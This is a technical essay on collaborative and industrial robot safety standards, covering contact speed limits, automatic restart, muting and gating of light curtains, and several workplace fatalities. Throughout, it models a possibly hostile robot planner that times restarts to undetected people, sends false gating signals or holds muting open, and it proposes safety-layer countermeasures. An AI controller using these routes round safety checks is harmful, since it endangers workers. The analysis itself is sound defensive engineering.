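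How hard a person may be hit is a separate matter, and it depends on mass. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066, as Svarny and colleagues apply it, treats a bump as two masses meeting through a spring. The highest relative speed is

v_max = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

For the chest they use a force F of 240 N on one square centimetre, a stiffness k of 25,000 N/m and a body mass m_H of 40 kg. The robot's effective mass m_R is half its moving mass plus its payload. For the unloaded iiwa, m_R is 12 kg and v_max is 0.50 m/s. If a wall behind the person keeps them from being pushed away, m_H can be set to infinity, which Manzardo and Vidoni describe as the more conservative assumption. Heavier arms then give the following limits.

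| Effective mass of the arm | Chest, person free to move | Chest, person against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 0.50 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 37 kg | 0.35 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 100 kg | 0.28 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 500 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| no upper limit | 0.24 m/s | 0 m/s |

For a person who is free to move, 0.25 m/s is a good rule. The limit never drops below 0.24 m/s however heavy the arm is, because beyond a certain point the arm pushes 40 kg of the person along and extra mass makes no difference. For a person against a wall, 0.25 m/s is too fast for any arm with an effective mass above 37 kg. Large welding and palletising robots are far above that, and at 500 kg, 0.25 m/s is more than three times the limit. The wall column still overstates the safe speed, because it includes only the energy of the moving arm and leaves out motors that keep pushing.

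A planner can influence nearly everything in this calculation. It chooses whether the arm approaches a person in the open or against a fixture. It chooses the load, and a 60 kg part adds the full 60 kg to m_R. It also chooses the posture, which the formula leaves out. Hoffmann shows impact measurements with the same speed, masses and stiffness, for which ISO/TS 15066 predicts the same force, but the measured forces differed by 100%. Force is proportional to speed in the model, so covering a twofold error would mean halving every speed in the table. The limit is also on relative speed, so when an iiwa moves at 0.42 m/s, a person who leans towards it at more than 0.08 m/s uses up the margin.

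For a light arm in an open space, an enforced reduced speed can by itself bound the severity of contact, if the designer has calculated that speed for the heaviest load and the worst posture. A heavy arm near a wall or a fixture needs either a stop before contact or a separate monitored limit on force. Universal Robots' table lists such a force limit for the tool and the elbow, with a tolerance of 25 N. The company's arms are light, however, and the same function on a 500 kg arm would act only after the arm had hit someone.

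## Automatic restart and the assumption that stops are rare

Slowing an arm early reduces the number of full stops but doesn't eliminate them. After each stop, a robot with manual reset stands idle until somebody presses a button. With automatic restart, the robot resumes once the sensors report that the zone is clear. If a cell stops twice an hour and waits two minutes for someone each time, automatic restart recovers almost four minutes an hour, or nearly 7% of production time.

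### What the button is for

ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, treats manual reset as a separate safety function. The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can check that nobody is inside. Pressing it only allows the control system to accept a separate start command. In many cells that command comes from the planner, so the reset may be the last decision a person makes before the arm moves again.

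The same standard permits automatic restart only if it cannot create a hazardous situation. For a robot, this means that nobody can be inside the hazard zone undetected. The sensor therefore has to keep detecting people until they leave, whereas stopping the arm in time only requires detecting them as they enter.

A light curtain, which is a row of parallel beams across an opening, detects a person only while they are breaking the beams. Someone who walks right through it can stand inside with every beam intact. There is nearly always room to stand between the curtain and the robot, because the curtain has to be far enough away for the arm to stop in time. In the example cell that distance is 2.22 m at full speed and 0.85 m at reduced speed, and a person fits into either gap. Suppose the cell stops 4,000 times a year, and one stop in fifty happens because someone walks right through the curtain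 to fix something. With a curtain alone and no restart delay, the robot would restart eighty times a year with a person inside. A laser scanner that covers the floor keeps detecting the person's legs, unless the person is behind a fixture or has climbed onto the conveyor.

Robot makers let whoever builds the cell choose between automatic and manual restart. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, updated in May 2026, a robot can resume either automatically or after a manual reset from a safeguard stop, which an external scanner or light curtain triggers. The company also lists a safety-rated start and restart interlock among the new requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025. The 2011 edition did not explicitly require one. A restart interlock normally means a function that prevents a machine from restarting by itself after a safeguard has tripped. Universal Robots does not state whether every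 cell must use the interlock or whether robots only need to have it.

### How a planner can multiply restarts

If the sensors cover the whole zone, automatic restart does not change the severity bound, which is the worst contact any planner can cause. The restarted arm has the same speed limit and protective stop as before, so it has stopped by the time anyone the sensors detect reaches it. The frequency bound, which is the maximum number of hazardous events per hour that any planner can cause, becomes much higher because it is no longer limited by how often someone presses the restart button.

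The expected number of hazardous restarts is the number of restarts times q, the chance that a "clear" signal is wrong. If q is 1 in 100,000 and a working year is 2,000 hours, two restarts an hour add up to 4,000 a year, of which an expected 0.04 are hazardous, or one every 25 years. One restart every six seconds adds up to 1.2 million a year, of which an expected 12 are hazardous.

A planner can trigger a stop every six seconds even if the person nearby stands still. Many systems calculate the separation distance from the arm's current speed. In the example cell, an arm at rest needs only 0.52 m, so with someone standing 1.5 m away the system reports that the zone is clear. The planner then commands full speed. As the arm accelerates, the required distance grows, and at about 1.3 m/s it reaches 1.5 m and the system stops the arm. (A monitor that allows for the speed gained during the reaction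 time would stop it slightly earlier.) Once the arm is at rest, the required distance is 0.52 m again and the planner can start over. If the arm speeds up as fast as it brakes, the whole loop takes about a second, and a five-second restart delay extends it to about six.

A planner can cause frequent stops without being hostile. A fixed program that always commands full speed and has no rule for a person at 1.5 m will keep causing them. A fixed field around the robot's base gives the planner less influence over stops, because people decide when to cross the line, but a planner that keeps dropping parts near the line will bring people across it often enough that stops are no longer rare.

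Both rates are high by the standards of safety equipment. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A rate of 0.04 hazardous restarts a year is one in 50,000 hours, and 12 a year is one in 167. The comparison is rough, because performance levels cover equipment failures, not people hidden behind fixtures, and many hazardous restarts would hurt nobody. Still, to match level d, q would have to be 1 in 2 million at the slow rate and about 1 in 600 million at the fast one. The second figure seems nearly impossible to demonstrate by testing.

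Setting q to one in 100,000 amounts to assuming that someone is in the zone undetected for 72 seconds of a 2,000-hour year. If those seconds come as three 24-second visits, a planner that restarts the arm every six seconds will do so about four times during each visit, while one that restarts it at random twice an hour will probably miss all three. A hostile planner that can see the visits needs only one restart in each, provided the safety layer has released the arm. Limiting the restart rate therefore helps greatly against erratic planners but much less against hostile ones, for which the number of undetected visits matters most.

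Manual reset has its own error rate. If the person at the button overlooks a hidden colleague one time in a hundred, the 0.04 falls to 0.0004, but only if that person's errors are independent of the scanner's. Often they aren't, because a fixture that hides somebody from the scanner may also hide them from the person at the button.

### Frequent stops and the parts that cut power

Frequent stops also wear out some of the stopping equipment. A stop that removes drive power opens a contactor, an electrically operated switch for heavy currents. Its contacts erode each time it breaks a current, and eventually they may weld shut, so that the power stays on.

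Makers describe this wear with B10d, the number of operations after which 10% of a batch will have failed dangerously. If the chance of failure per operation is constant, it is about 0.1/B10d, because 10% of the parts fail in B10d operations. For n_op operations a year, the mean time to dangerous failure is therefore

MTTFd = B10d/(0.1·n_op)

The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 gives default B10d values for designers who have no figure from the manufacturer. The default is 1.3 million for a contactor that switches its full rated load and 20 million for one that switches only a small load. The standard also limits a part's service life to the time in which 10% fail, which is B10d/n_op, or a tenth of the MTTFd.

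| Stops that cut power | Operations a year | MTTFd at full load | Time until 10% have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 an hour | 4,000 | 3,250 years | 325 years |
| 32 an hour | 64,000 | 203 years | 20 years |
| 600 an hour | 1,200,000 | 11 years | 13 months |

At two stops an hour, wear is irrelevant. The standard normally assumes a service life of 20 years for the whole system and caps the credited MTTFd of most circuits at 100 years. The contactor becomes the limiting part above about 32 stops an hour. At 600 an hour, it would need replacing every 13 months, which the maintenance plan of a cell designed for two stops an hour will not include.

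The performance level can fall as well. Under ISO 13849-1, an MTTFd of 10 to 30 years is medium and one of 3 to 10 years is low. If the other parts in the same channel have a combined MTTFd of 100 years, adding a contactor with 11 years brings the channel to just under 10 years, which is low. A category 3 circuit with modest self-checking that reached level d at two stops an hour would then reach only level b, even though only the planner's behaviour has changed.

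Only category 0 and category 1 stops cause this wear, since a category 2 stop leaves the drive power on. Universal Robots uses category 2 for the safeguard stop, so a planner that keeps triggering the scanner on one of these arms doesn't operate the power contactors. Exceeding a safety limit, however, causes a category 1 or 0 stop. A planner that repeatedly commands too much speed could therefore wear out the contactors with nobody in the room, if the cell restarted automatically after each violation. There is little reason to allow this, because a limit violation means that the planner or the controller has done something wrong, and somebody should look at the robot before it moves again.

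A category 1 stop wears the contacts less than a category 0 stop, because they open after the arm has come to rest and so break less current. A small safety relay between the scanner and the robot may switch at every stop, whatever the stop's category. With a B10d of 20 million and 600 stops an hour, it has an MTTFd of 167 years and reaches its 10% point after almost 17. Category 0 stops also wear the mechanical brakes, which have to stop the moving arm instead of just holding it still. Worn brakes may no longer stop the arm within the distance the designer allowed.

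ISO 13849-1 sets no general limit on how often the cell may trigger a safety function, but it does restrict category 2 circuits, which test themselves at intervals. Their ratings are normally based on at least 100 tests for every demand on the safety function. At two stops an hour, a test every 18 seconds is enough. At 600 an hour, the circuit would need one every 0.06 seconds. The standard also allows a circuit to test itself at each demand, provided it can still make the machine safe before anyone is hurt. If a circuit relies on the 100-to-1 ratio instead, its rating depends on the planner, because the designer estimated the demand rate from the planner's expected behavior.

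### Presses started by their own light curtain

Frequent automatic starts can be safe, and the metal-stamping industry has used them on presses that can take off a hand. A mechanical power press drives a heavy ram down onto a fixed bed to cut or shape metal. The operator usually starts a stroke by pressing two buttons at once, which keeps both hands out of the press, or by stepping on a pedal. Under presence-sensing device initiation, the operator puts in a part and withdraws both hands, and the press strokes as soon as the light curtain across the opening is clear. If a hand comes back during the stroke, the same curtain stops the ram.

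OSHA (2004), the US regulator of workplace safety, reviewed the history of this method in the United States. Its 1971 press standard prohibited the method. In 1976 the agency let one company, Interlake Stamping of Ohio, try it, partly because Sweden's safety board had reported no accidents from light curtains used in this way. In 1988 it allowed everyone with presses that can stop in mid-stroke to use the method, estimating an average productivity gain of 24.3% per press and national savings of $162 million a year. It required an outside organisation approved by the agency to validate each system at installation and again every year, a condition that industry and unions had both recommended at the time.

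Over the next 15 years, two organisations briefly expressed interest in becoming validators, but none applied. Without a validator, no company except Interlake could legally use the method on a mechanical power press.

OSHA interviewed eight people from industry and unions to find out why. The industry interviewees all gave the same reasons. A validator had to confirm that no single failure could cause an injury, but a press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission, so nobody could honestly confirm it. Validators would also have shared the liability when someone was hurt. Testing laboratories are used to checking one kind of product against one test standard, but this rule required them to judge a press, a curtain, a control system and the installation together.

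The rule's own guidance partly answered the first objection. Appendix D, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2023), explains that the rule does not require redundancy for clutches and brakes if good design, maintenance and inspection make them reliable enough. But the appendix is not mandatory, and a laboratory's lawyers would have been unlikely to rely on it when the rule itself seemed to require more.

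Appendix D also shows why the method can be safe at several strokes a minute. It allows only presses built so that a person's body cannot completely enter the bed area. An operator can reach in, but the curtain stays interrupted as long as any part of the arm crosses it. The shape of the machine therefore meets the condition for automatic restart, however often the press stops.

Other requirements address frequent use. A monitor checks the brake for wear, and the designer calculates the curtain's distance from the longest measured stopping time plus twice the increase the monitor allows. The control system must make the chance of two independent failures in a single press cycle negligible. A timer limits how long the press can stay armed while waiting for a stroke. The preferred maximum is 15 seconds, but the appendix allows 30 if the operator has other work to do between parts. After that,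 the operator has to re-arm the press by hand, so a press nobody is feeding can't strike when someone leans in and out.

The Illinois commerce department objected to outside validation, telling OSHA that light curtains could already be used to stop a press without it and that stopping a press is more critical than starting one. This argument is only partly convincing, because a false "clear" from a curtain that also starts the press can trigger a stroke while the operator's hands are still inside. If the curtain only guards a press started with two-hand buttons, a false "clear" is dangerous only when someone reaches in during a stroke.

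But manual starting isn't especially safe. In reports from 1994 to 2001, employers attributed 138 press injuries to accidental tripping of the press. In Oregon's compensation records, only about half of the people injured by presses were machine operators. Two-hand buttons protect only the hands pressing them, not a colleague reaching in from the side, while a light curtain protects anyone who reaches through it.

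The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but thin. Interlake reported a 30% productivity gain over its first five years, and its president said that no worker had been injured while using the system in 26 years. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, put amputations among press workers at 6 to 7 per 1,000. If that is a yearly rate, a company with ten press operators would expect about 1.7 amputations in 26 years and would have nearly a one in five chance of having none. One company's clean record would therefore not be enough to show that the method is safer than average. Europe has broader experience with the method, which presses there had used for decades. Germany and Sweden had state certification of the equipment until European rules replaced theirs and let manufacturers either certify it themselves or use a third party.

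The 2004 review concluded that OSHA should bring its whole press standard into line with the industry's 2001 standard, which allows the method without outside validation, but OSHA has not done so. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) reports that there was still no validator. Interlake had applied for a permanent exemption in 2011, but withdrew its request because of the cost of the extra conditions and removed its system in 2013. OSHA knew of no plant still running mechanical power presses this way. The 1988 rule still appears to be in force, since OSHA gave notice in September 2025 that it was extending the approval for the rule's paperwork.

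According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the planned update of the press standard will now only remove the duty to report specific injuries. The 2004 review described those reports as the only injury data that clearly concerned mechanical power presses, and NIOSH had proposed using such reports to track the safety of light-curtain starting. If the change goes through, a regulator that later reconsidered the method would have less injury data to use.

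### A restart with people inside

On 18 June 2016, a robot arm fatally injured Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. OSHRC's *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge's decision from the commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, describes the events from security footage and testimony. A machine in one of the plant's robot cells had stopped because of a sensor fault. Several employees, including two supervisors, went in through the front gate to find the cause, and Elsea followed. A robot then powered up and crushed her against another piece of equipment while she stood about half a metre from her supervisor, and she died the next day.

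Ajin's written procedure required employees entering a cell to put the robots in manual mode and open the back gate, which cut out the robots through an electrical interlock. Each employee then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that it couldn't close. Nobody hung a lock that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that workers had entered cells without hanging locks at least five times in the previous 15 minutes, in front of supervisors who did nothing. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and admitted that the machinery could not have energised if people had followed the procedure.

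A light curtain protected part of the cell. Employees could reach some sensors from the front while their bodies interrupted the beams, but to reach the one Elsea was trying to clear, they had to go fully inside, where no curtain detected them. This unmonitored space makes a curtain unsuitable for automatic restart, and ordinary maintenance in this cell regularly took people into it.

It is much less clear whether the accident was an automatic restart. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) states that the robot "restarted abruptly", and the judge's account of the footage describes the arm suddenly energising, but neither identifies the trigger. Someone outside may have pressed a button, or the program may have been waiting for a signal from the faulty sensor, in which case whoever cleared the fault would have started the robot. Welding dust often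 covered these sensors, and employees cleared them by wiping them with a hand. The case is good evidence that an arm can start with several people inside a cell, but it doesn't show how often automatic restarts happen. It also doesn't show that a manual reset would have prevented the death, and if a colleague did press a button, it shows that a manual reset would not have.

The personal locks would have worked whatever the trigger was. With a reset button, one person has to check that everybody else is out. If each person hangs a lock, the gate can't close until the last person out removes theirs, and no button, program or planner can override an open gate if its interlock works. But people have to hang the locks, and at Ajin they had stopped. Safety+Health reports that the agency plans to propose new lockout rules by November 2026, which would probably include computer-based controls for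 hazardous energy. Those could be easier to use than padlocks, but the protection would then depend on how well the control circuit is built and whether the planner's computer can reach it.

NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) had recommended a technical backup more than thirty years earlier. After a running robot killed a die-casting worker who had got past a safety rail, the institute advised supplementing gate interlocks with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors, so that the robot stops whenever a worker crosses the barrier. These would detect people on the way in, but only sensors that cover the space inside the barrier can help prevent a restart while someone is still there.

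### Remedies

Full-area presence detection is the way to reduce q. The designer places scanners or pressure-sensitive mats to cover every spot where a person could stand, crouch or climb, and closes off the rest with panels. This can make a cell more expensive and more cramped. Coverage has to be checked again whenever someone moves a conveyor or adds a rack, because the change can create a blind spot. If a person can still get into a corner that no sensor covers, the cell should keep its manual reset.

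A restart delay makes the robot wait a few seconds after the zone clears, preferably with a warning light and buzzer. A person at walking pace covers 8 m in five seconds, which is enough to leave almost any cell if they notice the warning and aren't stuck. The delay also limits the restart rate. If the shortest start-stop cycle takes one second and the delay is t_w seconds, no planner can cause more than 3,600/(1 + t_w) restarts an hour. The next table keeps q at 1 in 100,000.

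| Restart rule | Most automatic restarts an hour | Expected hazardous restarts a year |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3,600 | 72 |
| 5 s delay | 600 | 12 |
| 30 s delay | 116 | 2.3 |
| At most 4 an hour, then manual reset | 4 | 0.08 |

In a quiet cell with two stops an hour, a 30-second delay takes up one minute of each hour, far less than waiting for somebody to come and press a button. Beside an aisle where people cause 25 stops an hour, it takes up over twelve minutes. Even with this delay, the planner-independent limit of 116 restarts an hour is much too high, so a delay alone isn't enough.

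Slow restart reduces the harm when "clear" is wrong. If the safety layer holds the arm to 0.25 m/s for the first three seconds, for example, the arm moves at most 0.75 m in that time and an alert person can walk away. As with graded slowing, a monitor has to enforce the limit. Slow restart helps less when a person is standing between a heavy arm and a fixture.

A stop counter limits the frequency of stops directly. The safety layer counts automatic restarts over the past hour, and once there have been four, the next one needs a person at the button. This restores a low limit on frequency that doesn't depend on the planner, and a cell that normally stops twice an hour will seldom reach it. The count has to be kept in the safety layer, where the planner can't clear it, and it has to survive a reboot. Pressing the button should permit one restart without resetting the count, because a reset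 would allow another four automatic restarts. The right limit depends on the traffic, since four an hour would make a robot on a busy aisle unworkable.

The counter works well against the planner that keeps requesting full speed with a person 1.5 m away. With a five-second delay, that planner uses up its four automatic restarts in less than half a minute, and the arm then stays still until somebody comes to check it. The counter does little against a hostile planner that saves its restarts until someone is hidden from the sensors, so the sensors still have to cover the whole floor.

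## Muting and the assumption that the muted phase is harmless

A stop counter suits a cell that stops a few times an hour, but deliveries alone stop some cells much more often. If pallets enter through a light curtain, each one interrupts the beams and stops the robot. The usual remedy is muting. *Safe material flow* (2023), an article by the German sensor maker SICK, explains that ISO 13849 defines muting as a "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function. The curtain stays switched on, but the safety layer does not respond to it for a few seconds.

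### A pallet goes through

Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021) describes a typical arrangement with two photoelectric sensors in front of the curtain, M11 and M12, and two behind it, M21 and M22. Suppose the sensors in the example cell are 0.2 m apart, with the curtain in the middle, and a 1.2 m long pallet enters at 0.2 m/s.

| Time | Pallet | Effect |
|---|---|---|
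| 0 s | Front reaches M11 | Timer starts |
| 1 s | Front reaches M12 | Muting starts |
| 2 s | Front reaches the curtain | Robot keeps running |
| 3–4 s | Front reaches M21, then M22 | Muting continues |
| 8 s | Rear leaves the curtain | Beams are clear again |
| 9 s | Rear leaves M21 | Muting ends |

Muting starts only if M12 responds within a set time after M11, here slightly over a second. It continues only if M21 and M22 respond equally promptly and the object covers all four sensors at once, so nothing shorter than 0.8 m can get through. Another timer limits how long muting can last. A wrong sensor order, a late sensor, a broken wire or an expired timer ends muting and stops both the conveyor and the machine. To free a stuck pallet, the operator presses a button twice within four seconds and holds it down, which lets the conveyor move but not the machine.

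Muting lasts 8 s, but the pallet is in the curtain for only 6 s, so nothing blocks the opening for one second at each end. During those seconds, the close spacing of the sensors keeps people out by limiting the gap between pallet and curtain to 0.2 m, which is too narrow for almost anyone to stand in.

### What IEC 62046 requires

SICK lists the main muting conditions from the 2018 edition of IEC 62046, the standard on using light curtains and similar equipment to detect people. At least two independent signals must start the muting, and it must end as soon as any signal that maintains it disappears. The control system must check the signals' timing or order. A damaged or misaligned sensor must not start muting or keep it going. The designer must also guard against foreseeable misuse, including deliberate manipulation.

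ABB's *SF_MutingPar_2Sensor* (2020), the manual page for a ready-made muting program, quotes more specific wording from the 2005 edition. No single fault may cause muting, and muting may last only as long as the material needs to pass, after which all hazardous movements should stop. The muting sensors do not have to be fail-safe, according to ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, presumably because the checks on their timing reveal most faults.

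IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in July. It updates the muting requirements and adds an annex on estimating the reliability of muting sensors, so designers should check existing layouts against it.

The conditions in SICK's list concern only the signals, not what the robot is doing. ISO 13849 covers that separately by requiring other means to provide safe conditions during muting. SICK's example of such means at a pallet entrance is the pallet itself, which blocks the way in. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018) has separate clauses on muting for people and muting for materials. When people are meant to walk in, nothing blocks the opening, so the machine itself has to be harmless. Orlosky writes in *Specification and Use of Muting Functions on Light Curtains*, an article for an electronics distributor, that muting usually takes place during a safe part of the process.

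Muting a pallet entrance therefore assumes that only the expected object gets through and that the robot is harmless during muting. Either assumption would be almost enough on its own if it always held. In practice neither always holds, and a designer who trusts the sensors may never check what the robot could do.

### Telling a pallet from a person

Siemens warns that a person must not be able to produce the same signal sequence as the transported object. A photoelectric sensor responds to anything opaque, so treating its signal as proof that material has arrived can have severe consequences. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from Western Australia's workplace regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes how a robot palletiser killed an operator at a fertiliser factory. He accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm moved and trapped him against the rollers of the pickup station. A gap in the fence,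 not a muted light curtain, had let him in.

A person alone can't cover four sensors spread over 0.8 m, but a person with an empty pallet can. This matters when the load is a mesh container, because the holes make the sensor signal unstable. Some integrators respond by aiming the sensors at the pallet underneath. Von Pfeil, a director at Leuze, another sensor maker, writes in *Muting in practice* (2026) that this is not permitted. He also gives the standard's limit for the gap beside the load as 200 mm, and notes that real gaps are often much larger. A half-loaded pallet can leave room for someone to walk in beside it, and SICK mentions people riding in on one.

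ABB's manual requires a lamp showing that muting is active, but SICK points out that the lamp may tempt people to go in and that leaving it out might be better.

People and poor layout cause most of these failures, but a planner that controls the conveyor can make them worse. It can stop a pallet halfway through the opening, and the muting then lasts until the timer expires. A limit of 10 s would be enough in the example cell, but ABB's program accepts up to 120 minutes, so an integrator trying to avoid nuisance stops could let the planner keep the safeguard muted for two hours. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 also gives an example in which a conveyor signal controls the timeout. If that signal pauses the timer while the conveyor is stationary, the planner must not be able to influence the signal.

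Some newer devices avoid muting. SICK describes curtains that recognise the outline of a box or a car carrier while the uninterrupted beams stay active, and laser scanners whose protective field closes around the load. Von Pfeil describes a similar system with two scanners that reaches performance level d. These devices identify the object by its shape, so the planner does not have to signal its arrival.

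### Replacing the sensors with a control signal

The planner has more influence when its own signal helps to start the muting. ABB recommends a "muting enable" command from the machine's control system, which permits muting only when the process calls for it. Because this command is required in addition to the two sensor signals, a misbehaving planner that sends it constantly makes the cell no less safe than if the sensors alone controlled muting.

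In gating, however, the control signal replaces the sensors. In Leuze's version, as von Pfeil describes it, the control system signals the curtain shortly before a pallet arrives. If anything interrupts the beams within four seconds, the curtain treats it as the expected goods and suppresses the stop. SICK sells a comparable system called Safe Entry Exit, certified by the testing organisation TÜV, which also takes one signal from the process controller and the other from the curtain itself. Both systems save space and have no external sensors that could be knocked out of alignment.

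| Signal | What it shows | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Four muting sensors in order | An object at least 0.8 m long passed at about the right speed | A person pushing an empty pallet |
| Control signal | Software switched on an output | A programming error or an intruder |
| Interrupted curtain | Something opaque is in the opening | Anyone walking in |

The interruption is weak evidence of a pallet, because the same event normally means a person has entered. Once the control signal is on, a person only has to walk in to be treated as a pallet. The four-second limit catches a control signal that is stuck on, but not a new one sent at the wrong moment.

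The requirement that no single fault may cause muting provides little protection here. Gating arguably meets it, because a false control signal doesn't mute the curtain without a second signal. But anyone walking through can supply that second signal, with no second fault. If an erratic planner announces thirty pallets an hour that never arrive, people can walk through without tripping the curtain for up to two minutes of that hour. A hostile planner with a camera needs only one false announcement, sent as someone approaches.

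A planner that is merely imprecise can also create a hazard by sending the control signal too early. Von Pfeil says that the goods must be less than 200 mm from the curtain when the signal arrives, so that nobody can slip in ahead of them. At 0.2 m/s, the pallet covers 800 mm in the four seconds that the curtain's own time check allows. The curtain would therefore accept a signal sent when the pallet was still 800 mm away, which leaves plenty of room for a person in front of it. On a slow conveyor, only the timing of the control signal enforces the 200 mm limit.

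Gating can still be a sound choice if the planner's computer cannot write to the controller that produces the signal, and if that controller derives the signal from the pallet's measured position. That usually means putting at least one sensor back. If the planner can set the signal directly, the designer should assume that anyone may enter while the robot is running.

### Six seconds with an unguarded robot

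Muting began on machines whose mechanics determine when they are harmless. A letter to OSHA (1998) notes that the US press standard allows muting on the upstroke, while the ram moves away from the die. On a mechanical press, the angle of the crank determines whether the ram is rising or falling, so a switch on the shaft can reliably detect the safe phase. No command can make the ram come down while the crank is taking it up. (The letter's writer wanted more. He asked to mute a second curtain, inside the die space, for all but 30 degrees of the stroke.)

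A robot arm has no harmless phase. In a typical program, the arm works at the far side of the cell while a new pallet comes in, and the program sets a flag such as "robot is away". Muting logic that relies on this flag also relies on the planner. In the 6 s that the pallet takes to pass the curtain, a tool moving at 2.0 m/s can travel 12 m, enough to reach any point in the arm's range and return several times.

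The arm can therefore be moving at 2.0 m/s when it hits someone who enters beside the pallet. During muting, the worst possible injury is as severe as it would be with an unguarded robot, even if every sensor, timer and relay in the muting system works correctly. The monitored speed limit still applies, but nothing will stop the arm when a person comes near.

At thirty pallets an hour, the curtain is muted for 4 minutes of each hour, so only about one in fifteen of an erratic planner's worst movements would happen while it is muted. A hostile planner can time its worst movements to the muting by waiting for the next pallet or ordering one.

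### Holding the arm back

The fix is to have the safety layer check whether the robot is away. Universal Robots offers a safety-rated "safe home" output that can be active only when the joints are within 1.7° of their configured angles. An integrator can allow muting only when this output is active.

The safe-home output reports whether the arm is at home but does not keep it there. ABB's muting program checks its enable signal only when muting starts; after that, the signal "can be switched off" without ending the muting. If an integrator connects the safe-home output only to the enable input, the planner can bring the arm home, wait for muting to begin and then move the arm away. The safety logic therefore has to stop the robot whenever the arm leaves home while muting is active.

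Even then, the arm moves a little. Suppose the tool is 1 m from the joint that turns, so the 1.7° tolerance is 3 cm at the tool, and the arm accelerates as hard as it brakes, at 4 m/s². It passes the tolerance after 0.12 s. With the cell's usual 0.2 s reaction time, it reaches 1.29 m/s before the brakes take effect and stops 0.42 m from home, 0.65 s after it starts moving. A person coming through the opening walks 1.03 m in that time. With the usual 0.2 m allowance added, home must be at least 1.65 m from the opening. Someone already standing beside the arm could still be hit at up to 1.29 m/s.

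Holding a protective stop for the whole muted phase avoids this, because the planner's commands then have no effect on the arm. If M11 triggers the stop, the arm has a full second to come to rest before M12 starts the muting, and it needs only 0.7 s. If M11 fails to respond, the sequence is wrong and muting doesn't start. The stop takes about 8 s of production time per pallet, or nearly 7% at thirty pallets an hour.

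If that is too much, the arm can keep working in part of the cell. Universal Robots also has a safety plane that two inputs activate. The tool moves freely while the inputs are high, but when they go low, the safety system keeps the monitored points on the arm and tool from crossing the plane, to within 40 mm. The company warns that if the inputs go low when there is too little time or distance left to stop, the robot stops, but the tool "will pass the safety plane".

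The plane therefore has to be some way back from the opening. Suppose one signal mutes the curtain and activates the plane at the same moment. In the worst case, the tool is just short of the plane and heading for the opening at full speed, and a person is just starting to walk in. The distance D from opening to plane must cover the full-speed separation distance R, plus the plane's tolerance e and the length h by which a load extends beyond the monitored points:

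D = R + e + h

R includes the distance the tool travels past the plane while stopping. If the plane is permanently active, this overshoot disappears because the safety system slows or stops the arm before it reaches the plane.

| Term | Plane activated when muting starts | Plane always active |
|---|---|---|
| Tool passes the plane by | 0.90 m | 0 m |
| Person walks in while the arm stops | 1.12 m | 1.12 m |
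| Allowance, C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Tolerance of the plane, e | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| Distance to the opening, D, without h | 2.26 m | 1.36 m |

An integrator who places the switched plane at 1.36 m will see nothing wrong as long as the planner keeps the tool well back from the opening. If the planner moves the tool closer as the pallet arrives, the tool can end up 0.46 m from the opening, within easy reach of someone leaning in.

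The 0.90 m depends on braking, which varies with posture and load. Universal Robots' stopping-time and stopping-distance limits make the overshoot independent of the planner. The robot slows down whenever the arm could not stop within these limits, and the stop at a late-activated plane also stays within them. Their tolerances, 50 ms and 40 mm, add another 0.12 m to D.

The calculation also assumes that the tool is behind the plane when the inputs go low. A tool that has already crossed it stops where it is, perhaps right beside the opening. Another safety-rated output shows whether the tool has crossed, and the muting logic can block muting if it has. The pallet then interrupts an active curtain and stops the cell, which delays production but injures nobody.

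These distances protect people who reach in or take a step or two past the opening, but not someone who keeps walking, because a person can cover 9.6 m in 6 s and the arm can still move behind the plane. A plane is suitable only where fences, narrow side gaps or a second curtain keep people on their own side of it, and elsewhere the arm should stand still.

### The curtain comes back on

A machine can also stand still throughout muting and then kill someone when muting ends. NIOSH's *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007) describes such a death at an ice cream factory in Massachusetts on 16 March 2004. The palletiser, a machine that stacks goods on pallets, used a hoist to lift each empty pallet to the loading height. A cage guarded three sides of the hoist and a light curtain guarded the fourth. The machine switched off the curtain when a full pallet was ready to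 leave, and kept it off until two sensors detected the next empty pallet in position.

Sometimes the sensors failed to detect a broken or crooked pallet, and the machine waited. Operators routinely walked in through the inactive curtain to straighten it. A 45-year-old operator appears to have done this at about 1:30 a.m., though nobody saw him go in. Once the pallet was straight, the sensors detected it, which turned the curtain back on and raised the hoist. The hoist crushed him against the plate above before a colleague could stop it.

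The case shows how muting can fail when the sensors and the program do what their designers intended. The hoist did not move while the curtain was off. The curtain came back on after the operator had passed it, and his work on the pallet produced the start signal. The hoist was a simple machine that followed its program, so the case is not evidence about learned or hostile planners.

The muting apparently had no time limit either, since it lasted until a pallet was in the right place. A timer that stopped all hazardous movement and required a reset would probably have kept the hoist down, provided whoever reset it checked inside first. NIOSH recommended enforcing lockout, reducing the number of bad pallets, and exploring sensors that would stop the hoist when it met an obstruction.

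Even if the robot is held in a protective stop during muting, the same kind of accident can happen when muting ends and the planner regains control, because a person who came in beside the pallet may still be inside. The safety layer should therefore release the arm only under the conditions for an automatic restart.

After the accident, the ice cream company planned a second light curtain so that one of the two would always be active. In the example cell, the curtains would have to be at least 1.6 m apart, because the pallet has to stop muting the outer one before it starts muting the inner one. Anyone who slipped past the outer curtain and walked on would trip the inner one. A person who stayed beside the pallet could still get past both, so the side gaps at the inner curtain must be too narrow to walk through.

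## Protective zones sized to expected movement

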